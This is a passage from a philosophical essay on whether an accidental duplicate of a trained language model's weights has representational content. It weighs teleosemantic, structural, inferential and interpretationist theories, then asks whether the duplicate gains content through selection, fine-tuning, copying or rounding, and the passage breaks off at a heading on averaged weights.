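Schroeder, in *Monsters Among Us*, keeps the idea that content needs functions but looks for functions that don't come from the past. Suppose you use a saltshaker and a peppershaker to show how a bicycle crash happened. They are supposed to match the cyclists' movements because you are moving them with that aim, not because anyone designed them to, and they stop representing anything when you put them down. The lines on a street map, by contrast, are supposed to match the streets even when nobody is using the map. Evolution and learning work more like the map's designer, since they settle a thing's function in advance. Schroeder suggests that the brain may also contain mechanisms that act like the hand on the saltshaker, pushing other structures towards matching the world. If these mechanisms exist now, they can give those structures functions regardless of how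 the mechanisms arose.

Schroeder avoids history partly because of a case in which a newborn's auditory cortex happens to have the same wiring as a normal adult's, so learning never has to select anything there. If functions came only from selection by learning, she would grow up unable to represent sounds, although she would behave just like people who can hear. Similarly, the duplicate's weights happen to have the values that training would have given them.

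*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark 2023) lists the conditions Schroeder later gave for this kind of regulation. The system must be able to carry the information that it has reached its goal. It must feed information about its own state and output back in as input. What it does next must depend on that feedback in a way that brings its state closer to the goal. Body temperature regulation is an example. On this theory, the duplicate's B2 pattern is mistaken if something in the duplicate is pushing the pattern towards matching the square and hasn't yet succeeded.

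Nothing in the Othello model seems to do this. When the model runs, numbers pass through its layers in one direction. Later layers may revise what earlier layers calculated, but none of them compares the result with the board and sends back a correction. If the program adds the model's move to the list and runs the model again, that creates a loop of a kind, but the illegal A1 comes back like any other move, with nothing to mark it as wrong.

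Training did use feedback, but functions that come from control last only as long as the control does, so any functions the model got from training would have ended when training did. Schroeder's theory therefore seems to imply that the finished Othello model lacks content, just as its duplicate does.

The duplicate of a larger model might do better. Suppose it writes out the board, checks it against the list of moves, finds that nobody has played on B2 and corrects the square. This looks like regulation, and the duplicate could do it on its first run. But only the states that the checking affects would gain functions. Schroeder describes the general strategy as promising but leaves open whether it would work.

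### Functions from what would help

Nanay (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics without Etiology* that the selected-effects theory is circular. The theory bases a heart's function on what earlier hearts did, so it needs a way to tell hearts from other things. A deformed heart that can't pump is still a heart, so neither shape nor performance makes something a heart. The natural answer, that hearts are the things whose function is to pump blood, relies on function, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Nanay's *A Modal Theory of Function* (2010) also considers sorting organs by common descent. This would group an eagle's wings with the forelegs of ancient amphibians, because they share an ancestry, and so give the wings the function of crawling.

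Nanay instead defines a trait's function by what would happen if the trait performed it. When your heart skips a beat, it still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping would add to your inclusive fitness (roughly, your success and your relatives' success in passing on shared genes). Swampman's heart has this function too, because pumping would also benefit him. Only possibilities fairly close to the actual situation count. Wiggling your ears would be useful if it killed approaching predators, but that possibility is too remote to give your ears that function.

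On this theory, a state represents something if carrying information about that thing would add to the organism's fitness. More exactly, Nanay compares possible situations in which the state carries the information. Some fairly close situations in which this adds to fitness must be closer to the actual one than any in which it doesn't. He leaves the actual situation out of the comparison. Suppose someone throws a grenade at you, and you catch it and die because your brain state tracked it correctly. Nanay says the state still represented the grenade's position, because in nearby situations the same information would have helped you duck.

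The same reasoning could apply to the B2 pattern if making legal predictions played the same role for the duplicate as fitness does for an animal. In nearby situations, the pattern would carry information about B2 and the predictions would be legal. The pattern would therefore represent B2, though incorrectly in this game.

But the duplicate doesn't reproduce, so it has no fitness in the biological sense. If copies of the file count as its offspring, then anything that leads people to copy it would add to its fitness, which might include flattery as well as accuracy. Nanay also restricts the theory to states that guide action directly, such as the state that represents a cup's position, size and weight as you reach for it, and he excludes beliefs. The B2 pattern leads straight to a move, so it is a better candidate than a state that stores the capital of Australia.

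Nanay (2013), in *Artifact Categorization and the Modal Theory of Artifact Function*, extends the approach to things like corkscrews. He thinks their functions depend on the explanatory context rather than on design. The 2010 paper gives a biological example. For someone studying the eyelid's anatomy, its function is to blink, while for someone studying how the eye stays moist, its function is to keep the eye moist. Similarly, a researcher explaining the duplicate's legal moves could say that the B2 pattern's function is to track B2, even if the duplicate has no history and does not reproduce.

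Hundertmark points out that this flexibility is a problem because explanatory interests are themselves about things, so a theory that relies on them assumes some of the content it was supposed to explain. This matters less if the theory only has to explain a machine's content, because the researchers' interests can get their content in some other way. But then the duplicate's states would be about the board only because of what researchers want to know.

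### Hundertmark's dilemma

Both theories depend on dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as sugar's tendency to dissolve in water. Schroeder's theory requires whatever produces a representation to be disposed to change it when it doesn't match the world. Nanay's requires whatever uses the representation to be disposed to increase fitness when the representation carries the right information. Hundertmark argues that any theory of this kind has a problem if these dispositions depend on the rest of the body and the surroundings.

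A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve, but it is still soluble, because it would dissolve under standard conditions, which don't include cling film. Other dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. A knight in armour isn't vulnerable, even though an exact double without armour would be. The question is whether a representing system's actual body and environment help to determine its dispositions, as the armour does, or only stop them from showing, as the cling film does.

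If they are like the armour, content is too easy to lose. When you wear a blindfold, your visual system can't correct its states to match what is in front of you. On Schroeder's theory, those states would represent nothing, yet people can have visual images and hallucinations in complete darkness. Nanay's theory has a similar problem with an animal in a sheltered breeding programme, where nothing it does affects its fitness. The animal would have no representations that guide action, although it still acts.

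If the blindfold is like the cling film, your visual system keeps its disposition and your states keep their content. But then something must determine the standard conditions, which include enough light and healthy eyes with the right connections to the brain. Hundertmark answers that these are the conditions in which everything works as designed, and that an organism's design comes from past selection. A theory that relies on these conditions therefore depends on history and denies content to Swampman.

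The same choice arises for the duplicate. Suppose a bug in the program cuts off the layers that use the board patterns. If the actual program determines what the patterns are disposed to do, they lose their content when the bug appears and regain it when a programmer fixes the bug. If the standard program determines this, we need to know which program is standard. For the trained model, it could be the one that ran the model during training. For the duplicate, one could choose the program under which the file is most capable, which seems reasonable and doesn't refer to the past.

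But it doesn't explain the error about B2, which occurs when the program is working properly. To say that the pattern is disposed to match B2 under standard conditions, we would have to exclude this position from those conditions. We might exclude it because it is rare in the games people play. But if a new opening made such positions common, the pattern's content would change even though the file hadn't. We could avoid this by using the games in the training data as the standard, but the duplicate has no training data.

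Hundertmark considers several replies that supporters of these theories could give. They could accept that content comes and goes with circumstances, but that would make representations much less useful for explaining behaviour. They could describe standard conditions that don't depend on history, although nobody has yet given an account that meets all of Hundertmark's requirements. Or they could base functions on what things of a certain type generally do. Hundertmark finds this reply the most promising, but it brings back Nanay's problem of how to sort things into types. If all identical files belong to one type, for example, the duplicate might have content only because a trained model somewhere has the same weights.

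Hundertmark claims only that history is the most plausible source of standard conditions, and the dilemma doesn't prove that it is the only one. But the B2 case suggests that the missing account of these conditions matters, because without it these theories don't determine whether the duplicate has made a mistake.

### Maps and what counts as success

A different approach starts from resemblance. A network's internal structure can match something outside it, much as the distances between dots on a map match the distances between towns. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes language models in which the activation patterns for similar colours are closer together than those for different colours, and others in which activity along one dimension follows the order of historical events. The duplicates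 of these models would have the same internal maps.

Resemblance alone can't explain error. The duplicate's internal board has an extra disc on B2, so it is a slightly inaccurate map of the board in this game but a perfect map of another board that has a disc there. One could reply that it maps this board because the record of this game caused it. That seems right, but the disjunction problem remains, because the map is accurate if the B2 pattern stands for "an opponent's disc, or one of the unusual positions in which this pattern appears".

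Resemblance is also very common. Williams notes that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but the frog's brain doesn't represent asteroids. Williams therefore says that a correspondence can provide content only if the system exploits it. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the system's success at some task must depend on how well those relations match the ones outside the system.

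Some evidence suggests that language models meet the requirement about processing. Williams describes a study by Merullo and colleagues of how models name capital cities. At certain layers, the models add a particular list of numbers to their activations, which changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same numbers in a case where the model would otherwise have named China, it could produce "Beijing" instead, though the method had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Similarly, the edits to the Othello model's internal board changed its predicted moves. The duplicate would respond in the same way to all of these changes.

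The requirement about success is harder for the duplicate to meet. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard the news. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict what people write. Williams calls it promising to let the model's training determine which task it has. This approach draws on Shea, who counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilise the behaviour. On this view, a model trained only to predict text succeeds when its output is probable, while training on people's ratings can make truth part of the task.

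Williams also proposes an experiment to test which correspondence a model exploits. Researchers could adjust its activations to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, or to match the words people most often write together, such as "Australia" and "Sydney". If one adjustment improves the model's performance more than the other, the model is probably exploiting that correspondence. Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this experiment with the locations of cities. When they pushed a model's activations away from a city's correct coordinates, it became worse at naming the country. They measured whether the model's answers were true, but Williams argues that they should have measured whether the answers were probable, since their models had only learned to predict text.

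If training determines what counts as success, neither measure is right for the duplicate. The duplicate can't succeed at anything in the required sense, so it can't exploit a correspondence. Williams's account can give it content only if something other than training sets the task. The rules of Othello could do this for the B2 pattern, because they make A1 an illegal move regardless of the file's history. Someone would still have to explain why those rules apply to this file.

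*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) gives a reason to think that history alone can't fix content either. Imagine two models that learn from the same text but start with different random weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates slamming with doors and the other because it associates Benny with doors. The first seems to understand the sentence better, although both have the same connections to people's use of the words. Søgaard concludes that internal structure and external causes both contribute to meaning. Structure may matter more for colours, and chains of use for proper names. If so, the duplicate might represent turquoise but not the mathematician Peano.

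### Meaning as a place in a network

Perhaps the duplicate's states get their meaning from their relations to each other. Søgaard attributes a view like this to Piantadosi and Hill (2022), who hold that language models have inferential meaning but not reference. An expression's inferential meaning consists of its relations to other expressions. For example, part of the meaning of "car" is that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. Piantadosi and Hill point out that many meaningful words don't clearly refer to anything. The duplicate has the same internal relations as the trained model, so on this view it has inferential meaning from the start.

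The B2 pattern would then get its meaning, that an opponent's disc is on B2, from how the duplicate uses it. The pattern leads the duplicate to treat A1 as a legal move and B2 as an illegal one. Since the record contains no move on B2, the pattern conflicts with other information in the network, and one could call this conflict an error.

But the pattern's actual role includes appearing after this record. To call this appearance a mistake, we have to separate the connections that give the pattern its meaning from those that are faults. Both kinds are weights, and nothing in the file distinguishes them. There would also be no conflict if the rest of the network also represented B2 as occupied. The only mismatch would be with the board, and inferential meaning doesn't include any relation to the board.

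Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, also explain meaning by what happens inside a mind, but they don't think this helps language models. They are replying to Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a model's words can refer because of the words' history. Baggio and Murphy accept that this kind of account might suit names and words like "water", but they think it works badly for "democracy", which has no object at the start of its history, and for "here", which requires a speaker with a location. In their view, words are instructions to the mind, and only people refer to things. On this view, current models lack the cognitive systems that these instructions need, so neither the trained model nor its duplicate can refer to anything.

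They do allow that a model's text can be about something. A model's summary of some physics papers is about electrons if the same sentences, written by a person, would be about electrons. The duplicate prints the same sentences as the trained model, so its output would meet this standard immediately. If a chatbot's duplicate printed "There is a disc on B2", people could call the sentence false because of what it means when they use it. That wouldn't show that any state inside the duplicate is false.

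### Interpretation from behaviour

According to interpretationism, the duplicate has whatever beliefs the trained model has, because the two behave identically. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, we take the "intentional stance" toward a system when we predict what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals.

Abram Demski's forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* takes a similar approach to optimisation. Something is "historically optimised" if a process in its past optimised it. It is "structurally optimised" if we can predict its features by supposing that it is good at some task, whether or not anything made it so. Assuming that Swampman's thoughts are optimised to match the world explains a lot about them, just as a chess grandmaster's desire to win explains their moves. If structural optimisation is enough for meaning, Swampman's thoughts and the duplicate's states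 both have meaning.

This approach can explain why the B2 pattern is an error. An interpreter first supposes that the duplicate keeps track of the board and chooses legal moves. The interpreter can then predict the illegal A1 by adding that the duplicate takes B2 to be occupied by the opponent. Interpreting the pattern as "B2 is the opponent's, or this is one of those unusual positions" would make it true but wouldn't explain why the duplicate chose A1, so the interpretation that includes a mistake is better.

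Someone could also suppose that the duplicate's only goal is to print whatever its weights produce, in which case it never fails. This interpretation is useless to anyone who hasn't already calculated the output, but its uselessness may be a fact about people rather than about the duplicate. Søgaard reports that Frances Egan made a similar objection to Shea's account of structural correspondence. Egan argued that Shea relies on judgements about which explanation is simplest, and that such practical considerations shouldn't determine content in a scientific theory. A user may not care about this objection, since even Ryder's pragmatic content would justify saying that the duplicate got B2 wrong. But someone who wants content to be independent of interpreters needs more than pragmatic content.

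Demski identifies another problem with the view that structural optimisation is enough for meaning. Gas particles move at random, and somewhere in the universe some of them will briefly form "1+1=2". On this view, that accidental equation means something. One might reply that expecting gas to form true equations is a poor way to predict it. Demski doubts that this reply works, because we can consider this particular patch of gas at this particular moment.

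The duplicate differs from the gas because we can keep testing it. Someone who assumes that the duplicate tracks the board can predict its moves in thousands of new games, while the equation disappears at once. This difference wouldn't exclude Demski's other example, an accurate textbook that forms by chance out of space dust, because a reader of the first half could correctly predict that the second half would be accurate too. In a comment on the post, James Diacoumis suggests excluding such cases by requiring one mechanism that produces a state and another that uses it. Swampman has both mechanisms, as does the duplicate when it is running, but the dust has neither.

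### The price of including the duplicate

None of these theories would make identical files differ in content, but each has a different drawback. On Schroeder's theory, a duplicate that checks its own work could have content, but a trained model that never does so would not. Its supporters would have to accept that many successful networks represent nothing after their training ends.

Nanay's theory applies more easily to organisms formed by accident, because they can have fitness without ancestors. Applying it to a file of weights would require a substitute for fitness, and the most obvious one is the interest of whoever is explaining the file. That interest presupposes a mind, so the theory would lose much of its appeal as an account of content that doesn't already assume minds.

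On a structural-correspondence theory, the duplicate has detailed internal maps, which researchers can test by changing them. But if training doesn't determine what counts as success for the duplicate, the same map may be accurate for one task and inaccurate for another. A conceptual-role theory avoids this problem by leaving out the outside world, but then the duplicate's concept of the board square B2 can fit perfectly with its other concepts even if nobody has ever put a disc there.

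Interpretationism gives the best account of the duplicate's mistake, and that account doesn't depend on where the weights came from. Its supporters have to accept that some objects formed by accident have meaning, and that whether a state is mistaken depends partly on what makes a good interpretation. The second claim is easier to accept for the duplicate than for a person, because most people think they can be wrong about whether a square is empty even if nobody ever tries to interpret them.

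## Can the duplicate gain content by being used?

A historical theory can allow the duplicate to gain content later. The duplicate starts without a past, but it acquires one as people run it, test it and decide what to do with it. Several philosophers think a recent past of the right kind is enough, so an accidental creature could have no content when it forms and some soon afterwards. This view suits Swampman, whose brain changes all the time. A language model is a harder case because its weights are normally frozen, so using it doesn't change them.

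### A history can be short

Shea bases content on processes that make a kind of behaviour persist because of its results. Williams explains that Shea allows three. The first is natural selection, as when frogs that snap at flies leave more offspring, which also snap at flies. The second is an organism's own survival, as when a bacterium turns away from a harmful chemical and so lives to turn away again. The third is learning from feedback, as when a child claps, sees a parent smile and claps more often. Any of these can make an outcome count as a success, and the internal states that explain how the system achieves that outcome then have content.

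Something without ancestors can still survive and learn. Shea imagines a machine assembled by chance when an earthquake hits an engineer's workshop. It rolls along a bench and always stops at the same place. At first, stopping there is neither a success nor a failure. But if there is a power source there, then once the machine has recharged a few times, its tendency to stop there helps explain why it is still running. If interference then makes it stop somewhere else, it has failed, and one of its internal states has misrepresented its position.

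On this view, Swampman represents nothing when he forms, but he soon starts to represent things because he eats, avoids danger and learns. Shea finds this much easier to accept than the standard teleosemantic view that a creature with no evolutionary history would represent nothing even after a long life of learning. Landau and Keren think Shea's reply also applies to language models, since a model's states could get content from learning and from stable, successful use.

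However, Shea counts survival only for organisms. Otherwise a small rock in a stream could have the function of holding up a larger rock, because doing so keeps the small one in place. A weight file isn't an organism, so the duplicate can't gain content just by staying on a disk. (The machine in the workshop isn't an organism either, so it is unclear how strictly the restriction applies.)

### All at once or little by little

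In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor argues that content could come even faster. Lalor requires that the structures behind a contentful state remain in place for a reason that gives them a function. Evolution and learning both provide such reasons, but Lalor thinks a single act can too. Suppose Swampman forms just as the man he duplicates is about to shoo away a fly. Swampman's hand begins to move too, and his eyes follow a fly that happens to be near him. His success at tracking it is a reason for the tracking structures to stay as they are, so within moments his states are about the fly. He doesn't have to fail first, just as someone who rides a bicycle perfectly at the first attempt is still riding it.

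Lalor also considers whether Swampman could get all his content at once. If a process carried him from planet to planet and left him on one that suited his lungs, eyes and speech, his overall fit with Earth would be the reason he is here. But he could then think about the politician Pat Buchanan without having encountered the man or his name. Lalor therefore prefers a view on which Swampman gains content gradually. His states come to represent edges when he looks at a tree, and Buchanan when he hears the name.

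The same choice arises for the duplicate, because people are likely to keep or delete the whole file.

### Selection without copying

In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau explain how selection can work on things that don't reproduce. They imagine a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things aren't. One connection between its brain cells makes it eat when it sees red, and another when it sees blue. Only the first leads to food, so the brain keeps that connection and eliminates the other. Neither connection reproduced, but the surviving one now has the function of causing the rat to eat. On the usual teleosemantic account, its activity represents something edible.

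In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson defines a trait's function as whatever it did that helped its bearer to reproduce more, or simply to last longer, than others in the same population.

Kingsbury objected that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet hardness isn't their function. Garson and Papineau reply that the rocks don't form the right kind of population, because how fast one rock wears away has no effect on the others. Connections in a brain do affect one another, because they compete.

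Use could preserve a few things about a model with frozen weights. People can keep the file or delete it. During a conversation, the program keeps the text so far, and that text affects the activations. The weights can change only if someone trains the model again.

### Sixty days with the duplicate

On day 0, electrical noise writes the duplicate to an old disk at a software company. Nobody there knows that it matches another file. Interpretationists would attribute beliefs to it as soon as someone ran it, but on historical theories it has almost no content. Words like "and" and "or" may be an exception. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the meaning of such words may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions. The duplicate has the same internal relations as the trained model, so its patterns for these words might have meaning from the start.

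On day 1, an engineer finds the file, runs it out of curiosity and asks it 200 questions. It gets 174 right, including the capital of Australia. The engineer records the score, but the weights stay the same. If the duplicate had printed "Sydney", the weights responsible would still have been there for the next question. So the duplicate doesn't yet meet Lalor's condition, which requires its success to be a reason for its structures to remain in place. Swampman's brain, by contrast, would have begun to adjust if he had lost track of the fly. The duplicate has no content on day 1 under Shea's theory either, because the test hasn't made any of its behaviour persist.

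On day 30, the company has room on its server for one of three models. The other two got 151 and 148 questions right, fewer than the duplicate, so the engineers copy the duplicate to the server and delete the others. This looks like selection by differential retention, because the files competed for space and the duplicate was kept for its correct answers. It could probably also count as selection under Shea's theory, which includes selection among things that people pass on culturally. Answering questions correctly would then be a function of the file.

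The result would be stranger if functions required reproduction. Only the copy on the server would then have the function, because selection explains why the copy exists but not why the original does. Similarly, on one option Lalor considers, only the children of swampmen could have contentful states. Garson and Papineau's view avoids this result because the original was kept too.

The duplicate might instead get its function from the engineers' intentions. Shea points out that someone could use a glow-worm as a switch that turns on the heating when it gets dark. The glow-worm would then have a function, but only because of what that person wanted. Similarly, the engineers' intentions could make "Sydney" a wrong answer, but they couldn't explain how content arises in the first place, because they depend on minds that already have it.

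On day 60, the engineers fine-tune the duplicate on geography. Reviewers compare 5,000 pairs of answers about 40 countries, including Australia, and a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer. A training program then adjusts the duplicate's weights for three hours to get higher ratings from this second network. Williams argues that this kind of training, unlike text prediction, selects against inappropriate answers because of what they mean. Feedback now affects the weights, so under Shea's theory the states that produce the geography answers can gain content. Goldstein and Levinstein would presumably agree, since they base functions on what an arrangement of weights contributes to the training goal.

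The network also seems to contain the competition that Garson and Papineau require. The probabilities of all possible next pieces of text must add up to one, so anything that makes "Canberra" more probable makes "Sydney" or some other piece less probable.

Like the cyclist who gets it right the first time, the duplicate already answered most of these questions correctly, so fine-tuning may hardly change the weights behind those answers. Those weights can still gain functions. The rat's successful connection didn't have to change to gain its function, as long as it remained because of what it did. Similarly, the weights behind "Canberra" remain because changing them much would have lowered the ratings.

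Fine-tuning may give content to only some of the duplicate's states. After day 60, the state that helps produce "Canberra" may be about Canberra, while the states that produce a medicine's dose still have no function from fine-tuning. Both answers come from the same file, and both may be correct when read as English.

### From the file to its states

Before the fine-tuning, selection had acted only on the file as a whole. It's not obvious that this could make any particular state inside the file be about Canberra.

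The engineers never compared the duplicate with a version that lacked the Canberra state. They kept all its states together, including many that played no part in the test. If it had got Australia wrong, it would have scored 173 and they would have kept it anyway. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, but it acts over many generations on large numbers of animals whose hearts differ, so we can say that pumping made a difference. A single choice among three unrelated files doesn't involve that kind of comparison. On Garson and Papineau's account, a group of connections can gain a function as a unit if the brain strengthens the whole group. By the same reasoning, the unit here seems to be the whole file.

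Lalor suggests a reply while discussing whole swampmen. If the first generation survives and has children because its internal states fit the world, that fit helps explain why the second generation exists. This could give the states functions even though selection preserved them all at once. Similarly, the duplicate's right answers depended on many states working together, and all of them contributed to its survival. But this reply doesn't distinguish the states that mattered from those that were merely present.

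Shea's theory gives a better answer because it requires only the output of the whole system to have a function, not each state. A state gets content if its relation to the world helps explain how the system produces that output. So if researchers show that one pattern in the duplicate causes it to output the right city, the pattern is a candidate for content even though nobody selected it separately.

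But Shea also requires that the relation not be an accident. In the correlational version of his theory, the state must raise or lower the probability of some fact for a single underlying reason. States that track the prompt can meet this requirement, as the duplicate's board patterns do when a user types the record of an Othello game. Selecting the file for its good Othello moves could therefore give these patterns content.

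Stored facts are a harder case. The duplicate's weights originally favoured "Canberra" by luck. After day 30, there is a reason the file on the server answers most of the 200 questions correctly: a file that did badly would have been deleted. That reason barely applies to the question about Australia, since one more mistake wouldn't have led to deletion, and it doesn't apply at all to questions that nobody asked. Training explains a trained model's right answers both on the test and elsewhere, but the duplicate's right answers have no such shared explanation.

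So selecting a file can give content to some of its states, but it works much better for states that follow the prompt than for stored facts. Repeated selection would do more, because if the engineers made thousands of slightly different copies and kept deleting the worst, they would gradually be comparing individual states as well.

### Learning within a conversation

Models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Grindrod reports Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that a model may in this way gain "on the fly" functions that involve the world.

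Suppose that on day 2 an engineer shows the duplicate ten messages, each labelled "now" or "later". The labels fit both the rule that short messages are urgent and the rule that messages from Priya are. The duplicate labels a long message from Priya "later", the engineer corrects it, and it labels the next five messages correctly. The correction has made one pattern of activity prevail over another, much as the reward did in the rat. If this counts as selection, the duplicate briefly has a state about messages from Priya, long before anyone decides to keep the file.

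It's doubtful that this counts, because the correction is just more text in the prompt. If the engineer had included the long message with the right label from the beginning, the duplicate would probably have followed the Priya rule without making a mistake or getting any feedback, so nothing would have survived because it succeeded.

A trained model has another way to gain content. Garson and Papineau describe Millikan's idea of a derived function, using the chameleon as an example. Evolution gave chameleons a mechanism for matching their skin to their background. When a chameleon sits on a shade of yellow that none of its ancestors encountered, its new colour has the function of hiding it against that yellow. Similarly, if training gave a model a mechanism for following whatever rule the examples show, the model's new state could have the function of tracking messages from Priya. The duplicate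 has the same mechanism, but by accident, so the mechanism has no function from which the new state could derive its own.

Any content the duplicate gained from the conversation would also be temporary. The next conversation starts from the same file, with no trace of Priya unless someone copies the old text into the new prompt.

### Can content appear when nothing inside changes?

The duplicate's weights are the same on day 30 as on day 0, and it would give the same answers on either day. It seems odd that its states could come to be about the world because someone deleted two other files.

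Supporters of historical theories can reply that they already think two identical files can differ in content, so they have no reason to deny that one unchanged file can have different content at different times. Some facts about a person can also change without the person changing. For example, a woman who is asleep becomes an aunt when her sister has a baby.

But being an aunt doesn't explain how she sleeps, whereas content is supposed to help explain what a system does. Shea would say that content explains success, and that nothing the duplicate did on day 0 would count as a success. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an engineer could explain on day 1 why the duplicate prints "Canberra", and the same explanation would work on day 31. Richmond makes a similar point when he suggests sending Swampman to the laboratory sooner.

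The requirement of competition makes the problem worse. Imagine a second company with the same three models and the same test results, but enough disk space to keep them all. Its duplicate hasn't outlasted anything, so on Garson and Papineau's view it gains no function from the test. It is hard to believe that whether a model represents anything depends on its owner's disk space. Garson and Papineau could instead require only that the company would have deleted the duplicate if it had done badly. But a rock on the beach would also have worn away if it had been softer, so they would need another way to exclude rocks.

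### Is a few hours of use enough?

The trained model learned from an enormous body of text, while the duplicate has had 200 questions and three hours of fine-tuning. That seems very little to determine what so many states are about.

A short period of use isn't a problem in itself. Someone who falls ill after eating one oyster may avoid oysters for years, and that single meal explains the habit. Shea accepts that learning can happen in one episode and that stabilisation comes in degrees. A function based on a few hours of feedback may be real but explain less than one that has persisted through years of varied use.

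Derived functions could also extend the effects of a short training run. Williams reports that in some models, the step that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" can also turn "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Suppose Somalia wasn't among the 40 countries in the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning preserved this step because it led to the right capitals, the step's function might be to give the capital of whichever country the question names. The duplicate would then be making a mistake if it gave the wrong capital for Somalia, even though it never had any feedback about Somalia.

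This works only where one mechanism handles many cases. It doesn't help with the biography that is half right about each of two minor poets who share a surname. No general rule connects the poets to their dates and birthplaces, and nothing in the sixty days concerned either of them. The duplicate could run for years and there would still be no fact about which poet it had got wrong. Further fine-tuning on questions about one of them might settle the matter in an afternoon.

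## Do copied, merged or hand-written weights keep the history they need?

An ordinary copy of a trained model keeps the history that historical theories require, because the original's training determined the copy's weights. Developers also make working weights without training them, by averaging several files, having another network output the numbers, compiling them from a program, or drawing them at random until they pass a test. Under historical theories, most of these weights can have some content, but often less than trained weights would have, and sometimes only because of their makers' intentions.

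### What a copy inherits

If copied weights had no content, hardly any model in use would have any. Developers save the weights to a file when training ends, and every computer that runs the model loads them into its own memory, so anyone using a chatbot is almost certainly using a copy of a copy.

The account of copying in Millikan's 1984 book fits this case. On her account, one thing reproduces another in some respect if they are alike in that respect, natural laws explain why, and a difference in the original would have led to a corresponding difference in the copy. If a page had said "hat" instead of "cat", so would its photocopy. Millikan calls things that share a feature through copying from the same original a "reproductively established family". If earlier members did something that helps explain why the copying continued, later members have the function of doing it too.

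A copy of the weights meets these conditions. If a bit in the trained file had been 1 instead of 0, the same bit in the copy would also have been 1. The chance duplicate's bit would still have been 0, so the duplicate doesn't belong to the family.

Copying a model copies its weights, but not its activations, which the computer calculates afresh for each input. Millikan deals with a similar problem about hearts. Your heart isn't a copy of your mother's heart, but you have copies of some of her genes, and those genes have the function of building hearts. Hearts therefore form a family indirectly, through the genes that build them. In a copy of the Othello model, the weights correspond to the genes and the E4 pattern corresponds to the heart, so the pattern still has the function of tracking E4.

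Losing the records of a copy's origin doesn't change any of this. Suppose the company that trained a model goes bankrupt, its logs disappear, and a copy turns up years later on an unlabelled drive. Nobody knows who trained it or on what text, but its weights still have their values because of that training. Careful records also can't give functions to a copy of the chance duplicate, because the duplicate had none to pass on. If a technician swapped the labels on the trained file and the duplicate, anyone relying on the labels would be wrong about which one had a training history, and running the files wouldn't reveal the mistake.

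A line of copies can also lose a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of emus, whose ancestors used their forelimbs to fly but whose small wings no longer have that function. Some philosophers therefore base functions on recent selection. Suppose a company copies a chat model and spends years fine-tuning the copy to sort email. The weights that once helped it write sonnets may survive only because nothing has disturbed them. On a recent-selection theory, they could lose their old function even if the model can still write a sonnet.

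### A file rounded to fewer bits

Developers often round a model's weights to save memory. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 reduces the possible patterns for each weight from 65,536 to 16, so on average 4,096 different patterns end up as the same rounded value. Many different sets of original weights would therefore produce the same rounded file.

The rounded file can still be a copy, because Millikan's conditions apply to one feature at a time. A black-and-white photocopy reproduces the shapes on a page but not the colours. Similarly, the rounded file inherits the functions of whatever arrangements survive the rounding.

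Suppose rounding weakens the weights behind "Canberra" until the model prints "Sydney". Like the damaged pineal gland, the weakened weights can keep their old function of producing the right capital, so "Sydney" is a failure. But if rounding makes the model describe violins as edible, this new behavior has no function, because nothing in the original did the same thing. Rounding every weight to zero would leave nothing to inherit. There is no obvious point between these extremes at which a badly damaged copy stops being a copy.

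Rounding the weights of two trained models could produce identical files, even if the models disagree about a minor poet. Each file would inherit its functions from the model it came from, so the two could differ in what they represent despite having the same bits.

### A second training run

If a laboratory deletes a trained model and repeats the training with the same program, text and random seed, on hardware that adds numbers in the same order, it will get a file with the same bits as the old one. The new file isn't a copy, because changing a weight in the finished first file would not have changed the result of the second run.

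The second file has a complete training history of its own, so it doesn't need to inherit anything. In each run, the program kept the changes that improved the predictions. Like identical twins, the two files are alike because of shared causes, not because one is a copy of the other.

Training runs with different seeds start from different random weights, and some effects of those weights last. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave random sequences to untrained language models with vocabularies of about 50,000 pieces of text. One model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same piece after 10.2 per cent of the longest sequences, and with another seed it favoured a different piece. The strength of the bias varied a good deal between designs, but Li and colleagues found that such biases persist through training and used them to tell apart models that differ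 only in their starting weights.

So even a trained model has some features that came from noise. Such a feature can have a function if training kept it because it improved the model's predictions. A feature that remained only because training didn't remove it has no more function than the same feature in the chance duplicate.

### A random file that matches a hash

A hash is a short number, typically 256 bits long, that a program calculates from a file. People use it to check that a download is intact. Suppose the original model no longer exists but its hash is still on record, and an engineer generates random files until one has the same hash.

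The engineer would need about 10 to the power 77 attempts to find a file with the lost model's hash, and that file would almost certainly be useless. The model file has 1.984 billion bits, so around 10 to the power 597 million files share its hash, and nearly all of them are noise. The chance that the matching file is the lost model is almost as small as the chance of producing a duplicate of the model at random.

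Suppose this happens. The file has a causal link to the original, because the engineer would have rejected it if the original's hash had been different. But it doesn't meet Millikan's conditions for copying. If the original had favoured "Sydney", the engineer would have kept some other random file, and there is no reason to think that file would have favoured "Sydney" too. The engineer also didn't keep the file because of anything it does when someone runs it. So the file isn't strictly a chance duplicate, but it seems to have inherited almost none of the original's functions.

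The answer changes if the engineer still has the original and compares every bit of each candidate with it. If the original had been different, the engineer would have kept a file with the same difference. The process therefore counts as copying, even though it is extremely slow and each candidate came from random noise.

### Averaged weights

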